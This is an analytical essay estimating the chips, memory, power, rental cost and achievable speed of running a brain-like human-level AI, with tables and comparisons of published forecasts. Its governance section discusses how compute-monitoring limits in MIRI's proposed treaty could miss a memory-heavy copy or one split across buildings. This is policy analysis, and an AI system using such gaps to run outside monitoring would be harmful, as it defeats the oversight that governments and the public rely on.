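If a copy needs 100 TB of memory, the chip count is the same whether the copy needs 10^13 or 10^17 FLOP/s, because the H100s that hold the memory can already do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s between them. The chip count would then depend almost entirely on how much memory a copy needs, and most of the argument about FLOP per spike would not affect it.

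Byrnes's later figure of 100 GB changes only the top of the table. That would fill the memory of 4.2 RTX 4090s, 3.1 RTX 5090s, 1.25 H100s or about a third of a Rubin, so the chips that supply 10^15 FLOP/s for a copy would still have enough memory to hold it.

The table changes much more if a program can't use the matrix units. The number of chips needed for the arithmetic doubles for the gaming cards, but rises 15-fold for the H100 and 31-fold for Rubin. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a copy would need 40 RTX 4090s, 32 RTX 5090s, 50 H100s or 26 Rubins. A program that tracks individual spikes might therefore need fewer gaming cards than H100s, provided its memory fitted. A program that can use FP8 needs half as many H100s or gaming cards as the table lists, and less than a quarter as many Rubins.

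A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* who works on AI chips did a similar calculation, assuming 68 trillion synapses, each updated 1,000 times a second, or 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second. He calculated that 17 H100s could do this at their highest advertised speed and allowed for up to 48 in practice. But at one byte per synapse the copy would need 68 TB of memory, and 48 cards with 80 GB each hold less than 4 TB, so he multiplied the number of cards by 20, to 960. At $25,000 each they would cost $24 million. He guessed $50 million for the whole machine, which he thought AI companies could easily afford.

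### Where the published forecasts fall

Byrnes's 75% forecast corresponds to the top two rows of the table. At 30% utilisation, one RTX 4090 supplies about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s in FP16 or 10^14 in FP8. He is right if a copy can run with that much compute and the card's memory and bandwidth.

He also gives an 85% chance that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough to run a human-level AI at 20% of human speed or better. This target is much easier because running at a fifth of the speed cuts the arithmetic and bandwidth needed by a factor of five, and a 2033 card should be faster and have more memory. Yet it raises his probability by only ten percentage points, so most of his remaining doubt must be about large errors that a somewhat better card wouldn't fix, such as a missing principle of intelligence or a need for 10 to 100 TB of memory. He had already lowered both probabilities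 slightly after reading Cannell's criticism.

The forecasts on Metaculus are much higher. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2019) asks forecasters there how much computing power human-level intelligence will need. The question assumes that by 2075 somebody has built a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) or a computer that matches human intelligence. The system must think at about human speed, and the answer will come from a published estimate accurate to within a factor of five.

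The median forecast on Anthony Aguirre's Metaculus question, *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019), has fallen since Byrnes criticised it in 2023. It was then 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s in the low memory case. In about September 2024 it was 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, with 122 forecasters. It is now 9.9 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with 127 forecasters, or about 330 H100s in the same case.

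That is a threefold drop since 2023, which brings the forecast closer to Byrnes's estimate but still leaves it about 1,000 times his upper bound. The drop is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In 2024, the middle half of the forecast ran from 6.8 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or from 2.3 H100s to about 145,000.

Allowing for brain emulation probably explains little of the question's high median, since forecasters on another Metaculus question give only a 1% chance that emulation will be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. Byrnes found just one specific argument for such high numbers in the question's comments, from Aguirre, who wrote that he would be surprised if biology hadn't come within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information. Byrnes replied that an axon spends energy just to move a bit from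 one place to another, which involves no irreversible computation.

Others have reached similar numbers in other ways. The researcher known as davidad, replying to Byrnes on X, argued for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would be 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses.

### From chips to watts

A chip's rated power doesn't include the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1,275 watts per GPU, including the ordinary processors, memory and fans. Adding a tenth for cooling the building brings the total to 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, twice the chip's rated 700 watts. The 2,500-watt figure for Rubin already includes its share of the site's power. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 might draw 650 watts under load, including 450 for the card.

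| Requirement | RTX 4090s | H100s | Rubins | H100 power compared with the brain's 20 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s, 10 GB | 650 W | 420 W | 130 W | 21 times |
| 10^14 FLOP/s, 10 GB | 1.3 kW | 470 W | 210 W | 24 times |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, 10 GB | 13 kW | 4.7 kW | 2.1 kW | 240 times |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, 10 GB | 1.3 MW | 470 kW | 210 kW | 24,000 times |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, 10 GB | 13 MW | 4.7 MW | 2.1 MW | 240,000 times |
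| 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, 100 TB | 2.7 MW | 1.8 MW | 870 kW | 88,000 times |

The smallest figures for the H100 and Rubin assume that several copies share a chip, so someone running a single copy would have to power the whole chip. The last row is an upper limit, because most of the arithmetic units would be idle and idle chips draw much less power.

An American household socket supplies about 1.8 kilowatts, which is enough for the two gaming cards that could run a copy needing 10^14 FLOP/s and little memory. A copy needing 10^15 FLOP/s would take gaming PCs drawing 13 kilowatts.

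Published power estimates vary even more than the FLOP/s estimates behind them. In one online exchange about Carlsmith's report, a commenter estimated that running a brain would take 200 kilowatts, and another replied that a single 250-watt graphics card would be enough. The first assumed 10^15 FLOP/s and the second 10^14 operations per second, which explains only a factor of ten of the 800-fold difference in power. The second commenter's card was also faster than the assumed 10^14 operations per second.

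Most of the disagreement was about how many operations a computer gets from a joule. The first commenter used 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule:

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ (5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule) = 200,000 watts

He had taken this efficiency from a list of supercomputers. Such lists rank machines by 64-bit arithmetic and count the power of the whole system. The second commenter used NVIDIA's A100, the GPU before the H100. The A100 can reach more than 10^15 operations per second at 250 watts, or about 5 × 10^12 operations per joule, which is a thousand times better. But that speed is the A100's "sparse" rate for short numbers on its matrix units, and the 250 watts covers only the card.

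An H100's efficiency can be near either end of the range, depending on how it is used. It gets about 10^11 FLOP per joule from plain FP32 arithmetic and 2.8 × 10^12 from FP8 on its matrix units. At 30% utilisation in FP16, counting the power used by its share of the server and cooling, it gets 2 × 10^11. The 200-kilowatt estimate is therefore too high for a brain-like program on a modern GPU unless the program wastes nearly all of the chip's speed. The 250-watt estimate is too low for 10^15 FLOP/s, but about right for 10^14 if several copies share a newer chip.

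By any of these figures, the brain is far more efficient. The LessWrong commenter jrincayc pointed out that an AI doesn't have to match it, since a gaming PC can have a 1,000-watt power supply, enough for 50 brains. Byrnes makes a similar argument about the cost of electricity. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

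That is a good answer for one copy in a data centre. Power matters more for a robot that carries its own computer and battery, though a robot could instead connect to a computer elsewhere. Power would also matter if there were very many copies. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, enough to run roughly 700 million copies at 4.7 kilowatts each if people used it for nothing else.

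### What an hour costs

Hardware costs much more than electricity. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers of specialist cloud companies paid an average of about $2.74 per H100 per hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98, with Amazon charging $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and prepay. The electricity for one H100 and its share of the server costs about 14 cents an hour at Byrnes's rate.

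The next table uses the $2.74 price, which already includes electricity.

| Requirement | Electricity per hour | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s, 10 GB | $0.05 | $0.92 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, 10 GB | $0.47 | $9.20 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, 10 GB | $47 | $920 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s, 10 GB | $470 | $9,200 |
| 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, 100 TB | Up to $175 | $3,400 |

We can also work out how much hardware a person's wage would rent. At 30% utilisation, $15 an hour, the legal minimum wage in several American states, would rent 5.5 H100s, which supply 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s and hold 440 GB. A wage of $100 an hour would rent 36 H100s, which supply about 10^16 FLOP/s and hold 2.9 TB. A human-equivalent copy could run day and night, and it would cost less per hour than the person if it fitted within those limits.

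At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a copy falls below both cost thresholds if it can use matrix units and needs little memory. Without matrix units, the same copy would need 50 H100s and cost about $137 an hour, more than most professionals earn. At the latest Metaculus median, it would cost over $900 an hour, which very few jobs would justify.

Byrnes wrote in 2023 that even if he had underestimated the computing needed by a factor of ten, anyone could already rent eight linked A100s for less than $10 an hour. He argued that being able to create any number of AIs as capable as John von Neumann at that price would transform the world.

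The 100 TB case is expensive mainly for someone who wants only one copy. If 42 identical copies shared the 1,250 H100s, as the chips' bandwidth would allow, and each needed no more than about 10^15 FLOP/s, the rent per copy would fall from $3,400 to about $82 an hour. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* contrasts this with the brain, which runs one person and doesn't need to share its hardware. It suggests that the imbalance in today's GPUs could leave a few large companies controlling the market for running AI. That would follow if copies were large and nearly identical, but not if each copy fitted on a gaming card or if the copies had learned different things.

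The median forecast from 41 people on Metaculus is that an hour in the life of the first emulated human brain will cost $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000. At October's prices, $7,620 would rent about 2,800 H100s for an hour, far fewer than the 10,000 to 40,000 that a detailed emulation would need for its memory alone. Renting that many would cost $27,000 to $110,000 an hour, so the forecasters presumably expect prices to fall before anyone emulates a brain.

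### The prices AI Impacts expected

In 2015, Grace at AI Impacts tried to work out when hardware as powerful as the brain would become cheaper than a person. She estimated that one FLOP/s cost about $10^-13 an hour, so 10^15 FLOP/s cost $100 an hour. She expected the price to keep falling tenfold roughly every four years. At that rate, it would fall about 800-fold by December 2026, to about 12 cents an hour.

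The cost of computing has fallen much less than the trend predicted. At $2.74 an hour for an H100, 10^15 FLOP/s costs $2.77 an hour when the chip's matrix units run at full speed. That is 1/36 of the 2015 cost, but 23 times what the trend predicted. In plain FP32, the same speed costs about $41 an hour, which is still 1/2.4 of the 2015 cost.

This comparison is a little unfair to Grace, because she spread the price of buying hardware over its useful life, while rent also has to cover power, buildings, staff and profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, gives a purchase price in the *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty. It puts the cost of 16 H100s at very roughly $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to 71 cents an hour per chip.

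AI Impacts' page on human-level hardware also assumes five years of use, and gives a slightly lower 2015 price of $70 an hour for 10^15 FLOP/s. On that basis, the price of matrix arithmetic fell about 100-fold in ten years, compared with a predicted 300-fold or so. The trend was off by only a factor of three for someone who bought the chips and could use their matrix units. The price of plain arithmetic fell only sevenfold.

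Rents have also risen lately. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents rose 40% as demand for AI services jumped in early 2026. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised price for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Only chips released before 2020 got cheaper.

Newer chips don't currently get around this. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 an hour for the B200, from the generation between the H100 and Rubin. That is about three and a half times October's H100 price, but the B200 is only a little over twice as fast at FP16.

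Grace combined the 2015 price and the trend with several estimates of the brain to forecast when an AI could compete with a person earning $100 an hour:

- *Moravec's figure, about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.* This already cost only $3 an hour in 2015. It now costs about 28 cents on a shared H100 at 30% utilisation.
- *Kurzweil's 10^16.* Grace expected this to reach $100 an hour in about 2019. It now costs about $92, so the forecast came true, but probably several years late.
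- *Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18 for a spiking simulation.* The forecast was 2027. It costs about $9,200 an hour at the end of 2026, or $2,770 at the H100's full matrix speed, so it would take an extraordinary fall in prices to meet the date.
- *Their 10^22 and 10^25 for more detailed simulations.* These forecasts were for 2043 and 2055. At the rate at which rents have actually fallen since 2015, both look much too early.

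Hardware has passed Moravec's figure. Grace noted in 2015 that if Moravec was right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so either his figure was too low or, as Byrnes would say, cheap hardware wasn't enough without the right program.

Grace and Moravec also disagreed about what counts as affordable. Moravec thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace put the threshold at about $1 million, which is what a computer would be worth if it lasted three years and replaced someone earning $50 an hour. Her reasoning is better, because a $1,000 machine would cost only about 16 cents per working hour, hundreds of times less than it could earn. By AI Impacts' prices, $1 million bought about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 2015. It now buys 32 H100s, which supply nearly 10^16 FLOP/s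 at 30% utilisation.

Holding 100 TB in the fast memory of H100s would cost about $39 million. AI Impacts estimated that enough storage for a human brain, 10 to 100 TB, cost only $300 to $3,000 in 2015, but that would mislead anyone planning to run a copy, because it was the price of hard drives, which are far too slow. AI Impacts' prices for communication were a better indication of how expensive a copy could be. Matching the brain's communication performance, measured in TEPS, cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, thousands of times more than AI Impacts' lowest price for matching the brain's FLOP/s.

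### Who owns enough hardware

Byrnes says that one of his main reasons for asking how much hardware a copy needs is the control of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of a program that needs thousands of high-end GPUs, but it would be much harder for them to track one that runs on a gaming PC.

He reports that about 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold by early 2023, a few months after the card came out, and that most seemed to have gone to individuals. Many more have been sold since. If one card is enough for a copy, those first 130,000 cards could run 130,000 copies. If the owners could somehow link their cards together, they could run about 6,500 copies that each need 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, or about 31 that each need 100 TB of memory.

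MIRI's proposed treaty would leave hardware much more powerful than one gaming card unmonitored. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors can monitor. For other chips, it counts 990 TFLOP/s at FP16 as one H100-equivalent. MIRI describes 16 H100s as about what a well-funded university lab has, and says the limits should spare most household and personal use.

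Sixteen H100s supply 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 30% utilisation and have 1.3 TB of memory. A cluster just small enough to fall below the monitoring limit could therefore run four copies that needed 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 47 that needed 10^14 FLOP/s and 10 GB of memory each. It couldn't run one copy at the latest Metaculus median, which would take about 20 times as many chips, or one that needed 100 TB of memory, which would take almost 80 times as many.

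How many other chips the limit allows depends on which of their speeds the inspectors count. If they count FP16 matrix speed with FP32 sums, 96 RTX 4090s make 16 H100-equivalents. With FP16 sums, the cards are twice as fast, so 48 make the same total. The draft also has a second measure, a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it uses. Four Rubins just exceed the limit by FP16 speed, but two are enough to exceed it by the second measure at FP8.

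The limit makes more sense for training, which the draft says is its focus. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s at 30% utilisation almost seven years. It says that controlling the use of dangerous AIs already trained would need more invasive measures. It also warns that AI methods other than deep learning would probably need far less computing, so the agreement would not be robust to their success. A brain-like AI on a gaming PC is close to the worst case. To address this risk, the draft would restrict research that might lead to such an AI.

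Even without a new method, the monitoring limit would need to keep falling. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level drops threefold each year. If the limit had to fall at the same rate, it would go from 16 H100-equivalents to a single RTX 4090 in about four years. According to the draft, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend, and monitoring them is probably neither feasible nor desirable.

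A limit that counts only operations per second could also miss a brain-like copy. The draft treats memory as less important than speed, which is sensible for training today's models. But a copy that needs 100 TB and only 10^14 FLOP/s would be limited mainly by memory. Enough H100s to hold it would still exceed the limit many times over, because they would provide far more computing speed than the copy needs. A cluster of chips built with a lot of memory and little computing speed could run the same copy and might not count as large.

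A copy might also be split among several buildings. Christiano roughly estimates the brain's long-distance traffic at 10^9 bytes per second, or 8 gigabits per second. The draft covers chips in different machines if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than home internet connections. It also covers chips on slower networks if they work together on one task, so a split copy above the limit would still break the rules, but it would be harder to find.

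*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that a hardware limit set at the wrong level could make things worse. The post supposes that any human-level AI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and that one that avoids harming others has a larger minimum. An ethical AI has to do extra work, such as checking whether somebody is already using the atoms it wants, and a programmer could save hardware by deleting that part. A limit set between the two minimums would rule out every ethical AI while allowing unethical ones.

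A commenter objected that an AI built without knowing how to make it ethical has almost no chance of being ethical by luck. If so, a limit in the gap gives up almost nothing. The objection is strong if the chance is that small, but the author had in mind something like 10%. There is also little evidence that the gap is wide. An AI that can invent new technology already has to model other people in detail, and caring about them might take very little extra computation.

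The post also says that current high-end personal computers, or weaker ones, can probably run a human-level AI, which would put MIRI's limit far above both minimums. It cites Yudkowsky, Byrnes and a paper by its own author, so this mostly repeats the same small group of estimates. The author's earlier post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, shows where that last estimate comes from. It calls IBM's 2011 Watson computer, with 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and 16 TB of memory, probably dangerous. It notes that an RTX 4090 is about as fast but calls memory "a bit more of a limit". Matching Watson's memory would take around 700 of the cards.

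## What would it take to run a copy faster than human speed?

Extra hardware can speed up AI work by raising *throughput*, the total work that all the copies finish per hour, or *serial speed*, how quickly one copy finishes one train of thought. A hundred copies at human speed can review a hundred papers in the time a person takes to review one, but each review still takes that long. One copy at 100 times human speed would finish its first review in a hundredth of the time.

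If a job splits into independent parts, many copies at human speed do it as well as one faster copy, and they are easier to run because they don't have to wait for one another. Serial speed matters when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, and batching doesn't help with that because it improves only throughput.

### Why clock rates mislead

Neurons typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second. This ratio suggests that an AI could think at least ten million times faster than a person.

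*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why this is wrong. A GPU does almost nothing useful in one tick. On NVIDIA's A100, reading from the fastest cache takes about 30 ticks, and the next cache takes 200 to 350. The smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to use the chip well takes about 100. A typical language model does around 200 of these in a row to produce one token:

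200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

That is 50 tokens per second, or about 28 million clock ticks per token. The chip can go faster by running smaller multiplications, which finish sooner but leave some of its capacity unused.

A commenter who works on AI chips replied that special hardware could get much closer to the ratio of clock rates. By his count, an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers and reuses them for different weights. A machine with a separate multiplier for each of 175 billion weights could run perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but it would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100.

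The post's author objected that distance would limit the speed. With 10^15 multipliers, the chips would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross that area only about 300,000 times a second. The commenter answered that designers would split the machine into many chips with optical links. That keeps the clock fast but doesn't remove the travel time. He also expected that nobody would build it, because slower hardware shared among many users would earn more money from the same silicon.

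### N times the speed for N times the hardware

Running the program *N* times faster than human speed takes *N* times the FLOP/s and memory bandwidth needed at human speed. The program stays the same size, so it needs little more memory capacity. A faster copy learns more per calendar year, but even at 100 times human speed, a copy that learned 100 bits per second of its own time would add only about 40 GB a year.

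The table applies this rule to a copy with 10 GB of weights, under the same assumptions as the human-speed estimates (FP16 arithmetic on matrix units at 30% utilisation).

| FLOP/s at human speed | Speed | RTX 4090s | H100s | Rubins | Power, H100s | Power, Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10 times | 20 | 3.4 | 0.83 | 4.7 kW | 2.1 kW |
| 10^14 | 100 times | 200 | 34 | 8.3 | 47 kW | 21 kW |
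| 10^15 | 10 times | 200 | 34 | 8.3 | 47 kW | 21 kW |
| 10^15 | 100 times | 2,000 | 340 | 83 | 470 kW | 210 kW |

At October's rental prices, the H100s would cost from about $9 an hour in the first row to $920 in the last. But a faster copy also gets more done each hour, so by this rule an hour's worth of human-speed thinking costs the same at any speed. A program that can't use matrix units would need 15 times as many H100s, or about 5,000 in the last row.

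If a copy needs many chips just to hold its memory, those chips may have more bandwidth than it needs to run at human speed. Cannell's 100 TB copy fills 1,250 H100s, which have enough bandwidth for 42 identical copies at human speed. An operator could instead run one copy at up to 42 times human speed, if it needs 10^15 FLOP/s or less. If the copy's reads are scattered across memory and reach only 10 to 30% of full bandwidth, the limit falls to between 4 and 13 times human speed.

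### When chips wait for one another

Chips that share a step have to exchange partial results before any of them can start the next one. Adding chips shortens the calculation but lengthens this exchange, so doubling the number of chips does not always halve the time per step, contrary to the rule's assumption.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for the time a language model takes to produce one token on *G* GPUs:

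time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√G − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (G × bandwidth of one GPU)

Part of the time is spent exchanging results between GPUs. Each layer has four multiplications, done one after another, and each ends with an exchange. The G GPUs form a grid, so in each exchange results pass along a line of about √G chips and back, at one microsecond per hop. Another part is spent reading weights, and this time falls as more GPUs share the work.

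For GPT-3, which has 96 layers and 350 GB of 16-bit weights, the formula gives:

| H100s | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 ms | 10.4 ms | 83 |
| 42 | 4.2 ms | 2.5 ms | 149 |
| 200 | 10.1 ms | 0.5 ms | 94 |
| 1,000 | 23.5 ms | 0.1 ms | 42 |

The best number is 42. Beyond that, every GPU the operator adds makes the model slower, even if money is no object.

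The formula slightly overestimates speed because it assumes very fast hops and unlimited network capacity. It gives a maximum of 234 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, a smaller model, while the fastest GPU service in 2024 reached about 150. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* notes that with one common method, an exchange within a single eight-GPU server takes at least 30 microseconds, even for one byte. The paper also finds that a model's top speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the model about 26% faster.

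An earlier analysis, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (Steinhardt 2022), was much more optimistic. It considered dividing each multiplication into smaller blocks and spreading them over more GPUs. If each block is a fifth as wide and a fifth as tall, and the GPUs serve a fifth as many users at once, each GPU has 1/125 as much work. But it runs at a fifth of its former efficiency, so it finishes 25 times sooner, and each token costs only five times as much.

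Steinhardt warned that this stops working once delays of a few microseconds per layer take up most of the time. He estimated that a model with 160 multiplications in a row could still produce a token in about 0.7 milliseconds, or 1,400 per second. But that would take at least 500 GPUs, and he assumed a delay of only about 1.5 microseconds per multiplication, regardless of the number of GPUs. Erdil's formula, in which the delay grows with the number of GPUs, fits the speeds of real services much better.

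### A detailed emulation

The waiting problem is worst for a detailed brain emulation because its time steps are so short. The five-compartment model from Zanichelli and colleagues updates each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At *N* times human speed, the computer has 100/*N* microseconds for each step.

Suppose the emulation runs on 20,000 H100s, near the middle of the range it needs for memory. Each GPU holds 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron takes 345 FLOP per step:

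4.3 million × 345 FLOP ÷ (1.34 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 11 microseconds

| Speed | Time for each step | Left after updating neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 µs | 89 µs |
| 5 times | 20 µs | 9 µs |
| 10 times | 10 µs | None |
| 100 times | 1 µs | None |

About five times human speed therefore looks feasible on this fleet, but ten times doesn't. More GPUs would cut the 11 microseconds but wouldn't make messages travel faster. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts about as long as one trip across the network, so no number of GPUs would be enough.

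Even five times human speed is probably a ceiling. Nine microseconds is very little time for thousands of GPUs to exchange spikes, though they may not have to do it after every step, since a spike in a real brain often takes a millisecond or more to reach a distant neuron. Memory bandwidth is also a problem. At one spike per neuron per second, an emulation running at five times human speed would use over 80% of the fleet's full bandwidth. If scattered reads achieve only 10 to 30% of that bandwidth, the emulation could run at only 0.6 to 1.8 times human speed. The largest simulations so far, with much simpler neurons, have run far slower than real time.

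### A brain-like program with longer steps

The 0.1-millisecond step comes from the equations for ion channels. A brain-like AI that left out the ion channels could take longer steps, which would leave more time for exchanges.

Suppose a copy updates its network every 10 milliseconds at human speed. It would have 1 millisecond per step at 10 times human speed and 100 microseconds at 100 times. If arithmetic takes 30% of each step, the other 70% is available for exchanging data. Erdil's more precise formula, which uses delays from NVIDIA's communication software, gives the time each exchange takes.

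| FLOP/s at human speed | Speed | H100s | Time per exchange | Exchanges that fit in a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10 times | 4 | 8 µs | About 90 |
| 10^14 | 100 times | 34 | 19 µs | 3 |
| 10^15 | 10 times | 34 | 19 µs | About 36 |
| 10^15 | 100 times | 340 | 36 µs | 1 |

Ten times human speed looks achievable with room to spare in both cases. A hundred times is possible only if the program needs very few exchanges per step, and nobody knows how many it would need.

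The brain's parts are slow, so it can't do many steps in a row, which gives some reason to expect that a brain-like program would need few. The chip engineer who commented on clock rates pointed out that a person can react to something in about 300 milliseconds, roughly 100 of which are spent carrying the signal to a limb. If each stage of processing takes a millisecond, the whole reaction fits in fewer than 200 stages, about the number of multiplications a language model does in a row for a single token. If a program on 34 H100s needed one 19-microsecond exchange for each stage, exchanges alone would limit it to about 50 times human speed. With 10-millisecond stages, the limit would be about 500 times.

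A copy that fits on one chip avoids the problem. By the simple rule, one H100 could run a 10^14 FLOP/s copy at three times human speed, and one Rubin could run it at 12 times.

### How fast language models run

Current language models show what speeds operators achieve in practice. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second on its highest reasoning setting, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) reported around 40 for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

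Chips built for fast inference generate tokens much faster. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol runs on this hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in independent tests, 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs, and 23 times the median.

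| Model and service | Tokens per second for one user | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 40 | 12 times |
| Kimi K2.6, median cloud service | 43 | 13 times |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 16 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning setting | 54 | 16 times |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest GPU service | 146 | 44 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers | Up to 750 | 230 times |
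| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras wafers | 981 | 300 times |

People read a little faster than they speak. Steinhardt puts reading speed at 250 milliseconds per word, or about 5 tokens per second, while Epoch AI puts it at 10 tokens per second. The standard services therefore generate text 4 to 11 times faster than people read.

These ratios overstate how fast the models think, because much of their output is hidden reasoning. If GPT-6 Astra generated 100 hidden tokens for each visible one, its visible answer would appear at about a sixth of the speed of speech. With the same ratio of hidden to visible tokens, a model generating 750 tokens per second would answer at about twice the speed of speech.

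The wafer is fast because it keeps weights in memory next to the circuits that use them. Cerebras (2026) says each wafer has 44 GB of this memory and can read 21 petabytes per second, over 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. A large model still has to be split between wafers, but only a small set of numbers passes from one to the next. The actual speedup is at most 14-fold, which is good evidence that bandwidth isn't the only limit on a model's speed.

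A small brain-like copy would suit this hardware well. Xie and colleagues put the wafer's dense FP16 speed at 1.56 × 10^16 FLOP/s, an eighth of the advertised figure, which assumes that most of the weights are zero. At 30% utilisation, one wafer could run a 10 GB copy at 47 times human speed if the copy needs 10^14 FLOP/s, or at nearly five times if it needs 10^15. The wafer can also read more than a byte per operation, so its arithmetic units could stay in use even if the program used each weight only once, as one that tracks individual spikes might. The wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, roughly as much as the 16 H100s needed to match its arithmetic speed.

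Wafer systems would suit a large copy very badly. Holding 100 TB would take about 2,300 wafers drawing 57 megawatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts for the H100s. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one wafer system cost $450,000, so the parts alone for 2,300 systems would cost about $1 billion.

### What speed costs

Operators can also make a model run faster on the same hardware by serving fewer users at once. Xie and colleagues compare this to choosing between a bus and a Ferrari. A GPU that serves many users produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for each token.

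Some customers will pay much more for speed. The fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much as the standard mode and ran 2.5 times as fast, though its speed advantage later fell to about 1.75 times. Steinhardt's rule implies that running 2.5 times as fast should cost about 1.6 times as much per token. Some of the difference is probably profit, since Xie and colleagues believe that fast mode was Anthropic's highest-margin product. The rest may come from the delays that the rule leaves out.

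Better connections between chips reduce the hardware needed to run a copy faster. Xie and colleagues' firm found in tests that NVIDIA's GB300 system, which closely links 72 GPUs, produced 20 times as many tokens per GPU as H100s when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as many when each user received 120.

*Speculative decoding* is another way to save time. A small model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens in the time it would normally take to produce one. Epoch AI says this can double a model's speed at no extra cost. A brain-like program could do something similar if its next few steps were often predictable, which would depend on its algorithm.

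Making the model smaller also increases speed, but it lowers quality. Willison (2026) tried a small OpenAI coding model that the company said could produce 1,000 tokens per second. It drew a noticeably worse pelican on a bicycle than the slower, full-sized model. GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras avoids this loss of quality because it uses the same weights at the same precision as the standard version.

### Work that can't be hurried

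A copy that thinks 14 times faster won't usually finish its work 14 times faster. Cerebras compared the fast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on legal, financial and engineering tasks from GDPval, a test of professional work. The fast version finished only 5.6 times faster. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which rely less on other software, it finished 6.9 times faster.

If the model generated tokens 14 times faster throughout, about 12% of the original time on the GDPval tasks was spent on work the faster chip couldn't speed up, such as running tools. Even an infinitely fast model would then finish those tasks less than nine times as fast. But the 14-fold figure is a maximum, so the share the chip couldn't speed up may be smaller.

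Research involves much longer waits. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. It says the faster model lets them fit several rounds into a working day. The model can do that by speeding up the searching, coding and analysis around an experiment, but it can't speed up a training run on other chips or a biological process. Neurons grown in a dish, for example, take one to three months to mature. A copy running at 100 times human speed would wait at least eight years of its own time for them, unless its operator paused it or gave it other work.

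Suppose a job takes a person six hours of thinking and two hours of waiting for an experiment. At 10 times human speed, a copy would finish it in 2 hours 36 minutes. At 100 times, it would take just under 2 hours 4 minutes. If the number of chips needed grows in proportion to speed, saving those 32 minutes would take ten times as many chips.
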